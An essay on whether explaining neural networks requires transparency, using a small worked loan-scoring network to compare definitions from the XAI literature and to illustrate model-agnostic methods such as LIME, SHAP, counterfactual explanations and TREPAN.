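# Does Explainable AI Require Transparency? Model-Agnostic Explanations of Neural Networks

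## What transparency and explainability mean for a neural network

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to give people reasons for what an AI system does, such as why a bank's software refused a loan or why a hospital's software marked a scan as suspicious. The goal is almost as old as AI. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed programs that would work on statements in a formal language, so that people could follow and correct them. The expert systems that grew out of such ideas lost favour in the 1990s. Neural networks, whose rules nobody writes down, have since become the dominant approach.

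Whether a system must be transparent before anyone can explain it depends a good deal on what "transparent" and "explain" mean. Many people hold that it must, but model-agnostic methods, which explain a network's outputs by querying it without looking inside, seem to show otherwise. Mittelstadt warns in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the field has no broadly agreed definitions of either term, and that his own usage may contradict other people's.

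### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small functions, called units or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple activation function. Stein and Raidl (2026) define a neuron this way in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. A unit's output for a given input is called its activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

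A training algorithm sets a network's weights. It runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. In an image network, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers might come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects. Programmers do not design these edge detectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes the developers' position: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

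The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. It has one entry per input, and anyone who has the weights can compute it. (The same word also names the rate at which the training error changes with each weight, which is what the training algorithm uses. Explanation methods mostly want the gradient with respect to the inputs.)

### A network small enough to follow

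Suppose a lender scores applicants with a network that has two inputs, income x1 and debt x2, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two hidden units, "hidden" meaning that they sit between the inputs and the output, and one score f:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- f = 2·h1 − h2

The lender approves a loan when f is 0.5 or more. The function max(0, ·), a common activation function, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights into h1 are 1 and −1, the weights into h2 are 1 and 1 with a bias of −1, and the weights into the score are 2 and −1. These weights are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short, rather than learned through training.

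For an applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.5, the activation of h1 is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and that of h2 is 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3. The score is 2 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the lender refuses the loan.

At this point, the gradient for each input is the product of the weights along each path to the score, summed over the paths. For income, the path through h1 contributes 1 × 2 = 2 and the path through h2 contributes 1 × −1 = −1, for a total of 1. For debt, the path through h1 contributes −1 × 2 = −2 and the path through h2 contributes 1 × −1 = −1, for a total of −3. Near this applicant, a small increase in debt therefore lowers the score three times as much as an equal increase in income raises it.

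That holds only while both hidden units are on. When a unit's sum drops below zero, its paths go dead and the formula for the score changes. With two units there are four cases:

| Income and debt | Units that are on | Score | Gradient (income, debt) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income above debt, sum above 1 | h1 and h2 | 1 + x1 − 3·x2 | (1, −3) |
| Income above debt, sum below 1 | h1 | 2·x1 − 2·x2 | (2, −2) |
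| Income below debt, sum above 1 | h2 | 1 − x1 − x2 | (−1, −1) |
| Income below debt, sum below 1 | neither | 0 | (0, 0) |

These four rows contain everything the network does, apart from the borderlines, where neighbouring formulas give the same score.

### Access and understanding

Whether this network is transparent depends on whether we mean access or understanding. If the lender keeps the three formulas secret and gives out only scores, the network is a black box to the applicant, even though anyone who saw the formulas could follow them in a few minutes. A developer could also publish every weight of a network that has billions of them, and a reader of the file would still learn hardly anything about why the network gives the outputs it does.

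Mittelstadt's definition of a black box covers both cases, since the observer may either lack access to the internals or have access and find them too complex to interpret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also distinguishes proprietary functions from those too complicated for any human to comprehend, and she puts deep networks in the second group. Her main example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, which US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. By her account, three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest equally well. Commercial secrecy is therefore at least part of what keeps defendants from learning the reasons for their COMPAS scores. Disclosure would remove that obstacle, but it would not help anyone understand a function too complicated for humans to follow.

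In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets secrecy aside and asks what remains opaque to skilled people who have the program in front of them. She asks for, among other things, "structural transparency", which requires understanding how the code, as written, brings about the result. She says explicitly that being able to read the code is not enough. A neural network's weights pose the same problem more severely, because they don't even have the comments and variable names that help a reader through ordinary code.

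(There is also a use of "transparency" that concerns people and institutions. Mittelstadt himself reserves the word for information about how an AI system was designed, tested and governed, and files questions about how the model works under "interpretability". On that usage a company can be perfectly transparent about a model that no one understands.)

### Three levels of understanding

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls transparency the opposite of "blackbox-ness" and considers it at three levels: the entire model, its parts, and the algorithm that trained it.

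A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the inputs and the weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The loan network passes easily. Simulatability depends much more on a model's size than on its kind, so Lipton concludes that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Other writers classify models by kind. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) reports the convention that decision trees and linear regression count as transparent and deep learning as opaque. A large survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), grants simulatability to a network with a single unit, but its overview table denies all three levels to networks with several layers. The loan network has a hidden layer and a schoolchild could simulate it, so the table can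 only be a rule of thumb, though a good one, about networks of the size people actually use.

*Decomposability* requires that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the loan network, h1 has one because it is the amount by which income exceeds debt. But h2 is the amount by which income and debt together exceed 1, and it is not obvious what that would mean to a lender. The survey just mentioned treats the levels as nested, so that whatever is simulatable is also decomposable. The loan network makes this doubtful, since one can do all of its calculations without knowing why h2 is there. Lipton cautions that even weights that look self-explanatory can be misleading. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

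*Algorithmic transparency* is about training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at one unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton finds no such guarantee for deep networks. Their training procedures work very well, but researchers do not understand how. More access would not solve this, because a network's designers already see the whole training process. Stein and Raidl call this condition learning opacity and attribute it to the dynamics of training, in which the final weights depend sensitively on the random starting weights and the training data, and each update feeds into the next. They conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. Their argument is conceptual and relies on an analogy with complex systems in nature, so it makes the conclusion plausible but does not measure how much of the opacity would remain with better theory.

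Gaining transparency at one level can reduce it at another. A linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of a deep network, in which case its training is well understood but its inputs are hard to interpret.

### When "transparent" and "opaque" describe the same network

Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) use a different scheme in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, a survey of machine learning in the natural sciences, separating three terms by what each involves. Transparency concerns the method, interpretability concerns the model together with data, and explainability concerns the model, the data and a human being.

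They define a method as transparent if its designer can describe and motivate the processes that set the parameters and produce the outputs. They assess a neural network's model, design and algorithm separately. The model is transparent because its structure and its relation of inputs to outputs "can be written down in mathematical terms". The design often is not, because people tend to choose the number and size of layers by trial and error. The algorithm is only partly transparent, because its steps are easy to state, but settings such as the learning rate are guesswork, and a second training run will usually not reach the same solution.

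Roscher and colleagues call a neural network's model transparent, while most other authors call it opaque. Roscher and colleagues quote Lipton's definition and describe their own view as closely related to it, and the two differ only in the test they apply. Roscher and colleagues ask whether someone can write the function down, while Lipton asks whether someone can grasp how it works. The loan network passes both tests. A network with ten billion weights passes the first, because its formula is of the same sort, but fails the second, because that formula has ten billion terms. The first test is also very easy to pass. By Roscher and colleagues' own count, essentially all the scientific applications in their survey are model-transparent, so the label does little to distinguish one network from another.

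Published weights therefore make the function available for study, but someone still has to study it to produce an explanation. The other two terms in the scheme help describe what is missing.

Interpretability, for Roscher and colleagues, means presenting some of a model's properties in terms a person can understand, and it always involves data. "For the applicant at (0.8, 0.5), debt counts three times as much as income" is an interpretation in this sense. It doesn't appear anywhere in the weights, and it took a particular applicant to get it. (Usage varies here as well: the 2019 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* treats "interpretability" and "transparency" as names for the same property.)

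Whether that sentence also explains the refusal depends on who is asking. An applicant may want to know what to change before applying again, and a regulator may want to know whether the rule is lawful. A loan officer may want to know whether there is any good reason to mark people down when income and debt are both high, as h2 does. Answering that takes knowledge about lending, which the formulas don't contain. This is why Roscher and colleagues hold that explainability "usually cannot be achieved purely algorithmically", and why they count "Why this decision?" and "Why a different decision for this very similar case?" as requests for different explanations. Many papers on explanation methods use "explanation" in a less demanding sense, for what Roscher and colleagues would call an interpretation, so a claim about what explanation "needs" can be true in one sense and false in the other.

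### Who has which access today

Access is the easier half to settle, because developers decide it when they release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the options from least to most open. Outsiders may have no access to the model, use it only through an app, send it requests from their own code, or also adjust it through the developer's service. More open releases let them download the weights, and the most open also include the training data and code.

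As of October 2026, the models on the market are mainly either closed-weight or open-weight. The leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed-weight, as Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* noted in August, so outsiders can only query them. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models. News' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) names Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM as the frontrunners among these, with Meta's new Muse Spark Open as a challenger. But Meta keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

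Even with query access, a researcher may not be able to study the neural network on its own. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, runs a hidden procedure on it and outputs text, where the procedure may include filters before and after the model or more than one model. Someone who queries such a product is therefore studying the whole system. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also points out that some interpretability research needs the parameters themselves, which a query interface does not supply.

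Developers who release a model's weights usually withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can inspect the finished network but can't see how it was made. Releasing weights is also not a reliable sign of openness about anything else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on the information they make public, found some prominent open-weight developers to be quite opaque, while Writer, a company that had not released its weights, scored high.

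A loan applicant usually has less than any of this: one input, one output and a letter.

### One output or the whole model

Finally, Schwalbe and Finzel distinguish local explanations, which account for an individual decision, from global ones, which account for the model and its logic as a whole. Mittelstadt notes that to explain a single output, it can be enough to name one aspect that led to it, such as a critically influential input value, without retracing every step. By contrast, following an entire model from inputs to all possible outputs is currently practical only for relatively simple models.

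A local explanation of the applicant's refusal might be that the surplus of income over debt contributed 0.6 to the score, enough for approval on its own, but h2 then took off 0.3 because income and debt were both fairly high. This is correct and complete for this case, but the lender learns very little from it about other applicants. Someone with income 0.5 and debt 0.35 also scores 0.3 and is also refused, but h2 contributes nothing to the score, and the gradient there is (2, −2) instead of (1, −3). Lipton similarly warns that a saliency map, which shows the gradient over the pixels of an image, may look very different after a single pixel is moved.

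Worse, the third row of the table shows what looks like a defect. Someone with income 0.5 and debt 0.8 scores −0.3, but if their income rises to 0.6 and their debt stays the same, their score falls to −0.4. A lender would surely want to know this before using the network, and the explanation of the refusal at (0.8, 0.5), though accurate, does not reveal it.

The defect is easy to find here because the table has only four rows. Each additional hidden unit can double the number of on-off combinations, so a thousand units allow up to 2 to the power of 1,000, though many of these will never occur. Unless such a network happens to compute something simple, any account of the whole network that a person can read must leave most of it out, even if that person has all the weights.

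## Why explanation is usually held to require transparency

Roscher and colleagues state the requirement in half a sentence: "transparency is required to explain a model." The sentence comes without an argument, but the reasoning that makes it plausible runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain an output is to say what produced it.
2. What produced it is the model's internal computation.
3. Nobody can report a computation that they cannot inspect.
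4. So nobody can explain an output without transparency.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. It is about internal access, meaning the ability to read the network's weights, activations and gradients. An argument about understanding would have to replace "inspect" with "follow", and it would then imply that nobody, including the developer, can explain any output of a network with ten billion weights. That is hard to accept, so the version about access is the one worth examining.

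### The premise that model-agnostic methods reject

A defender of model-agnostic methods denies that explaining an output means saying what produced it, at least if "what produced it" has to be the inner workings. On this view it is enough to say what the output depended on. Take the applicant whom the lender refused, with income 0.8 and debt 0.5. Had the debt been 0.4, the score would have been 0.6 and the lender would have approved the loan. The applicant can find this out by submitting a second application, and it is true whether the score comes from h1 and h2, from some other network, or from a clerk with a lookup table. It is also a causal claim and not just a correlation, since only the debt changed between the two applications. (It is causal about the score, of course. Nothing follows about whether people with less debt are more likely to repay.)

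Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take the opposite side in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defending what they call the Explanatory View, on which knowledge of a model's internal mechanisms is "necessary for understanding the model's behaviour". They argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its outputs, the computation that leads to them, and that researchers should extract this explanation instead of making up another that happens to fit. They compare a network seen only from outside to an oracle. People may have reasons to believe an oracle, such as a good track record, but those reasons are unrelated to what it predicts.

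That is a good reason to want the internals when deciding whether to believe a network, but it doesn't show that the applicant's sentence about debt fails to explain the refusal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in any case, want explanations of networks themselves, as objects of scientific interest, and set aside explanations of a network's results in a task such as medical diagnosis. They also list other kinds of explanation, which cite statistical relevance, purpose or general laws, to distinguish mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms, from related approaches. In a footnote, they say they don't mean to imply that those approaches are useless.

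*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) traces much of the dispute over whether neural networks are explainable to differences in what people expect from an explanation. Networks can be made explainable if an explanation only has to justify an output by identifying the attributes behind it. People who expect an introspective account, which also covers how the network used those attributes, have more reason to doubt that networks can be made explainable.

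The premise about inspection is also weaker than it looks. Because the loan network has only two inputs, a patient person could work out all four formulas in its table by querying it, without seeing the weights. People who do have the weights still have to infer most of what they report. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken the features that a network computes with to subatomic particles, which researchers have to posit and then look for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that researchers often infer what an internal component does by intervening on it, which involves measuring behaviour, and calls the split between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading". Still, someone who can switch off h2 and watch the score can run an experiment that someone who can only change income and debt cannot.

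### What "requires" can mean

People who say that explanation requires transparency may be making any of four claims: that this is true by definition, that explanation methods need access to the model's internals, that explanations are unreliable without that access, or that nobody can check explanations without it. Different evidence would refute each claim.

Some writers make the requirement true by definition. Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues (2021), in *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms*, define explainability as "translating transparency insights into something that is understandable to a human", so there must be some transparency to translate. But they count any insight into a model as transparency, including insight into its behaviour. Under that heading they list LIME and SHAP, which score how much each input contributed to an output, and counterfactual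 examples like the applicant's debt of 0.4. All of these can work from queries alone, so the requirement can be met without looking inside the model. An applicant who finds out from a second application what would have changed the decision has gained transparency in this sense.

*Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025), a survey, is blunter: "When AI systems can be explained, it is transparent". Taken literally, this makes transparency a necessary condition for explanation. But the survey describes transparency research as concerning the openness of a model's structure and processes, and in that sense the sentence is false of any closed model that someone has explained from outside. A more charitable reading is that explaining a system makes it transparent, in which case transparency is a result of explanation.

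Writers disagree about whether explainability includes transparency or the reverse. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) presents a taxonomy, which it credits to Lipton, that places transparency and interpretability under explainability. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the EU's AI Act, makes explainability one of two dimensions of transparency, and allows that people can learn why a system produced an output even when they cannot understand how. Experiments cannot refute a definition, and evidence can only show that other people use the words differently. For example, *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review of medical research, accepts explainability that developers add after training by analysing "an otherwise opaque model".

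As a claim about method, the requirement is that explanation techniques need access to a network's internals to run. This is true of some techniques, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output score back through its layers to the inputs. But LIME is a counterexample to the general claim, because it only queries the network for its outputs on inputs near the one being explained.

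The claim about truth is harder to refute. The worry here is that an explanation made from outside may be false of the network, however sensible it sounds, and much of Rudin's case for using interpretable models instead rests on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that two models with identical input-output behaviour may carry out radically different computations. It is easy to build such a twin for the loan network. Give it four hidden units:

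- two that pass income and debt straight through
- one that computes max(0, x2 − x1), the amount by which debt exceeds income
- h2, as before

Then let the score be 2·x1 − 2·x2 + 2·max(0, x2 − x1) − h2. When income exceeds debt, the third term is zero and the first two give twice the surplus, as in the original. When debt exceeds income, the first three terms cancel. Both networks therefore give every applicant the same score, so no number of queries would reveal which one the lender runs. But no unit in the twin computes the surplus of income over debt. "The surplus contributed 0.6" describes a step in the original network, whereas in the twin, income adds 1.6 and debt subtracts 1.0.

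Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's activations, layer by layer. An explanation that derives the score by first calculating the surplus is behaviourally faithful to both networks but explanatorily faithful only to the original.

The claim about truth holds for statements about internal steps, since an outsider who sees only scores could get the steps right only by luck. But queries can settle statements about particular scores, so the claim is wrong there. Most of what LIME and similar methods produce falls between these two cases, because it is a simplified summary of how a network behaves. Whether the summaries are accurate enough is an empirical question. An experiment on networks whose workings researchers already know would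 count against the transparency requirement if explanations made from queries turned out as accurate as those made with the internals.

Someone who accepts all this might still say that nobody can tell a true explanation from a false one without the internals. Refuting this claim would require a test that reliably catches false explanations using only queries. Such a test exists for simple cases. For example, if a loan officer says that a debt of 0.4 would have been low enough, the applicant can submit that figure and see whether the loan is approved.

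Tuia, Roscher and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Collective Agenda on AI for Earth Science Data Analysis*, suggest visualising the processes within a network to check whether it reaches correct decisions for the wrong reasons, known as the Clever Hans effect. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans by varying the conditions, without examining what happened inside the horse, and found that Hans mostly failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

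Queries are much less useful for verifying claims about all possible inputs. Anyone with the table can verify that "more debt never raises the score" in the loan network, because none of the four gradients has a positive debt entry. Someone with only query access could submit a million pairs of applications without finding an exception and still not have proved the claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* applies the same reasoning to capabilities: behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one.

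### "Usually" and "strictly"

A single explanation produced without internal access is enough to show that explanation doesn't strictly require it, even if most methods, or the most informative ones, do. It can still be good advice for people who want good explanations to get internal access if they can, and several of the published statements, read in context, amount to little more than that advice.

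The clearest case is Roscher and colleagues, whose sentence is about explaining "a model", which they distinguish from explaining its output. They say outputs can be explained by combining a black box's input-output relations with knowledge of the subject, with "no necessity of a transparent or interpretable model". (This is hard to reconcile with their remark elsewhere that interpretability is the prerequisite for explainability.) They call this kind of explanation the lowest degree of explainability, because most such work explains the result scientifically without explaining why the algorithm arrived at it. One of their examples is a network by Stewart and Ermon that takes a video and outputs, say, the height of a thrown object over time. The laws of motion explain the heights but not how the network got them from the pixels.

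When Roscher and colleagues discuss model-agnostic methods, they write only that transparency "can assist" in the interpretation. Their classification of scientific applications fits this weaker wording. In both groups where researchers explain the model itself, the design is transparent and the components are interpretable. In another group, researchers explain outcomes by relating them to the inputs, although neither the design nor the training algorithm is transparent. Because Roscher and colleagues selected these examples, the pattern can't show that explaining an opaque model is impossible, but it does show that they accept explanations of an opaque model's outputs.

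In 2021, Tuia and colleagues, including Roscher, used even looser wording, listing interpretability "and potentially transparency" as prerequisites. They consider transparency of the weights "not absolutely necessary at this stage", since analyses of the inputs, such as LIME, can supply interpretations. But they think understanding the Earth system itself requires a model of causes and effects that is transparent by construction.

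Some recent statements are about what makes an explanation good. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, holds that good explanations "should uncover" a network's internal structures. An explanation can fall short of that standard and still be an explanation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* comes closest to strictly requiring transparency, but only for certain purposes. It says that analysis of the internals "becomes necessary" when someone has to verify how a model produces a behaviour, and not just that it does so under test conditions. Its examples include finding intentions that the outputs don't reveal and giving safety guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs. It considers less demanding methods useful for triage and debugging, and treats work on the internals as a complement to them, partly because that work takes so much computing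 and researchers' time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise grant that the best explanation depends on what its user wants to do with it, and that a guarantee may call for more precision than monitoring. For example, a lender who has to certify that more debt never raises anyone's score needs the formulas or something equally strong, but an applicant deciding how much debt to pay off before trying again doesn't.

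## How explanations are built from inputs and outputs alone

Model-agnostic methods explain a network by querying it. Most start from the case that needs explaining, change some of its inputs and record what happens to the output. A loan applicant does the same thing less systematically by sending in a second application with a lower debt to see how the lender's network responds. The methods differ in which changes they try and how they summarise the results.

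### A linear model around one case

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", relies on the idea that a function too complicated to describe everywhere may still be close to linear near any one input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) therefore fit a linear model to the black box's outputs for inputs near the one being explained, and use the linear model's weights as the explanation. The linear model is a local surrogate, meaning a simple model that imitates a complex one only near that input.

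LIME needs the case x, query access to the model f, and a few settings. It then goes through four steps:

1. Make many variations z of the case. For a text, this means deleting words at random, and for an image, greying out random patches of similar pixels.
2. Submit each variation and record the output f(z).
3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the case, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). The setting σ determines how wide the neighbourhood is.
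4. Fit a linear model g to the outputs, with errors on the heavily weighted variations counting most.

In symbols, LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is a readable description of z, such as a list of the words that remain, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to infinity for any g that uses more than K features, so K caps the length of the explanation.

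The loan network has two numerical inputs, so small changes in income and debt replace the deleted words. The refused applicant, at income 0.8 and debt 0.5, scores 0.3. Raising income to 0.9 gives 0.4, and raising debt to 0.6 instead gives 0.0. Dividing these changes in the score by 0.1 gives a slope of +1 for income and −3 for debt, and the surrogate is g = 1 + x1 − 3·x2. This is the formula in the first row of the network's table, and its slopes are the gradient, which earlier required the weights to calculate. Three queries were enough because the network is exactly linear around this applicant.

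The weighting matters when some variations are further from the applicant. A variation with income 0.2 and debt 0.5 scores 0, but the surrogate predicts −0.3. This variation is 0.6 away from the applicant, so with σ at 0.2 it gets a weight of about 0.0001 and hardly affects the fit. A variation 0.1 away gets a weight of 0.78.

Explanations of this kind can expose real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of the test posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. On a fresh collection of web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%. They also trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs, which ended up calling an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture and a husky if there wasn't. They showed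 ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, and 10 of them trusted it while 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. (They were looking at the pictures for the second time by then, which may account for part of the change.)

"Why Should I Trust You?" measured faithfulness directly by running LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features per case, so the features that mattered were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME can find the right features in simple models, but the experiment didn't test whether the weights LIME gives those features are right, and none of the models was a neural network.

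LIME fails when the readable features can't represent what the model responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No single patch of the photograph is responsible for the label, so greying out patches doesn't explain it. LIME also fails when the model is strongly nonlinear near the input being explained, because no linear model will fit there. Anyone can detect this second failure without seeing inside the model, by measuring the surrogate's errors on the variations already queried. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing that measurement to the user.

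### Dividing the score among the inputs

A slope describes the effect of a small change. Someone might instead want to know how much of the applicant's score of 0.3 is due to income and how much to debt. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributes. When they are used to explain a model, the inputs are the players and the output is the winnings. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP method on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

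With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The second bracket is the difference that i makes when it joins the group, and the first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly that group comes before i. So φᵢ is the average difference that i makes if the inputs join one at a time in random order.

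Most models can't run with an input missing, so the absent inputs need stand-in values, called the baseline. With a baseline of no income and no debt, four queries cover all the groups:

| Inputs at the applicant's values | Query (income, debt) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Income only | (0.8, 0) | 1.6 |
| Debt only | (0, 0.5) | 0 |
| Both | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 |

Income raises the score by 1.6 if it comes first and by 0.3 if it comes after debt, an average of 0.95. Debt doesn't change the score if it comes first and lowers it by 1.3 if it comes after income, an average of −0.65. The two averages sum to the score of 0.3.

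For this applicant, debt is three times as important as income according to LIME, but less important than income according to the Shapley values. Neither result is wrong, because LIME estimates a slope and Shapley values give each input's share of the total. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, shows that a single prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of its inputs, and that two common families of methods look for different ones without making this explicit. She adds that sometimes neither gives a complete view of how the model reached its decision.

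Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values because no other additive scores satisfy three conditions. The scores and the baseline output must sum to the model's output, a missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input makes at least as much difference in every group as before. LIME's usual settings violate the first condition, the third or both. But the proof takes the treatment of absent inputs as given, so it doesn't justify any particular baseline.

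The main practical problem is the number of queries. Each group needs its own query and n inputs form 2ⁿ groups, so an explanation with 20 inputs takes 1,048,576 queries. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing the values exactly is NP-hard, so no known general algorithm avoids this kind of growth. Practical software therefore queries a sample of the groups.

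KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version, turns the calculation into a weighted linear regression like LIME's. A group of s inputs gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of groups of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full groups, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on the baseline and on the case itself. In the loan example, the two scores must therefore sum to 0.3 while staying as close as possible to the effects of income and debt alone, 1.6 and 0. Those two figures sum to 1.3 too much, so subtracting 0.65 from each gives 0.95 and −0.65 again. With 20 inputs, a group of one has a weight of 0.05 and a group of ten has a weight of about a millionth, so the nearly empty and nearly full groups affect the fit most. Lundberg and Lee report that KernelSHAP needs fewer queries than earlier sampling methods for similar accuracy.

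### The smallest change that would have sufficed

Counterfactual explanations dispense with scores for the inputs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define them as statements that the model gave output p because certain variables had certain values, and would have given p′ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. To find one, they look for the input x′ that minimises

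λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the original input x. They then raise λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

For the refused applicant, y′ is 0.5, the lowest score that gets a loan. A debt of 0.5 scores 0.3 and a debt of 0.4 scores 0.6, so the debt that scores 0.5 lies between them. A debt of 0.45 scores 0.45, which narrows the range to between 0.4 and 0.45. Halving the range a few more times gives a debt of about 0.433. The explanation is that the lender would have approved the loan if the debt had been about 0.433 instead of 0.5. Changing only income also works, but it would have to be 1.0, the top of the scale.

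Before scaling, the change in debt is smaller than the change in income, at 0.067 against 0.2. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by how much that variable typically differs from its median among applicants, so that a change counts as large only if it is large for that variable. If the typical difference is 0.05 for debt and 0.2 for income, the scaled changes are 1.33 and 1.0, and raising income to the maximum is the closest counterfactual. The closest counterfactual therefore depends on how changes are scaled, and it may require a change that a person cannot make. These are two reasons to give people several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues advise.

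In one experiment, Wachter and colleagues trained a network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. They then looked for changes to these inputs that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. With a plain distance measure, the method produced values of 0.3 and 0.9 for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, it produced an earlier grade-point average of −1.6 for one student. A better distance measure removed the impossible grades. The counterfactuals for two Black students then involved a better exam score and being white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But race may matter even if no counterfactual changes it, because each counterfactual describes only some of the things that a decision depends on.

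The title of Wachter and colleagues' paper describes what the applicant receives rather than how they produced it. They ran the search with ADAM, an optimiser that follows the gradient, and they say the search is efficient because neural networks have gradients to follow. The loan example shows that queries can replace the gradient when there are two inputs, but with hundreds of inputs, a search by queries alone may need very many queries. Wachter and colleagues suggest that companies could offer an "auditing API", a service through which applicants or auditors could request counterfactuals or compute them themselves.

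A counterfactual may also stop holding when the model changes. If the lender retrains the network before the applicant has paid off the debt, 0.433 may no longer be enough, unless the lender has promised to honour it.

### A readable copy of the whole network

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals explain one output at a time, whereas a global surrogate imitates the network across all its inputs. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) describes TREPAN, a program that queries a network to build a decision tree, a flow chart of tests on the inputs that ends in a prediction.

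Ordinary tree-building software learns from a fixed set of examples. Each test divides the remaining examples, so the tests near the bottom of the tree are based on very few. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that pass all the tests leading to the current point in the tree and having the network classify them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each test. It extends the tree at the point where another test could most improve the match with the network. To find that point, it multiplies the fraction of inputs that reach each point by the fraction of those on which the tree and network disagree. A test can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which keeps the tree short. TREPAN stops when the network classifies nearly all the inputs at each end point the same way, or when the tree reaches a set size, which was 15 tests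 in the experiments.

The experiments covered four data sets. C4.5 is a standard program that builds trees directly from the data. Fidelity is the percentage of test cases that TREPAN's tree and the network classify the same way.

| Data | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
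| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

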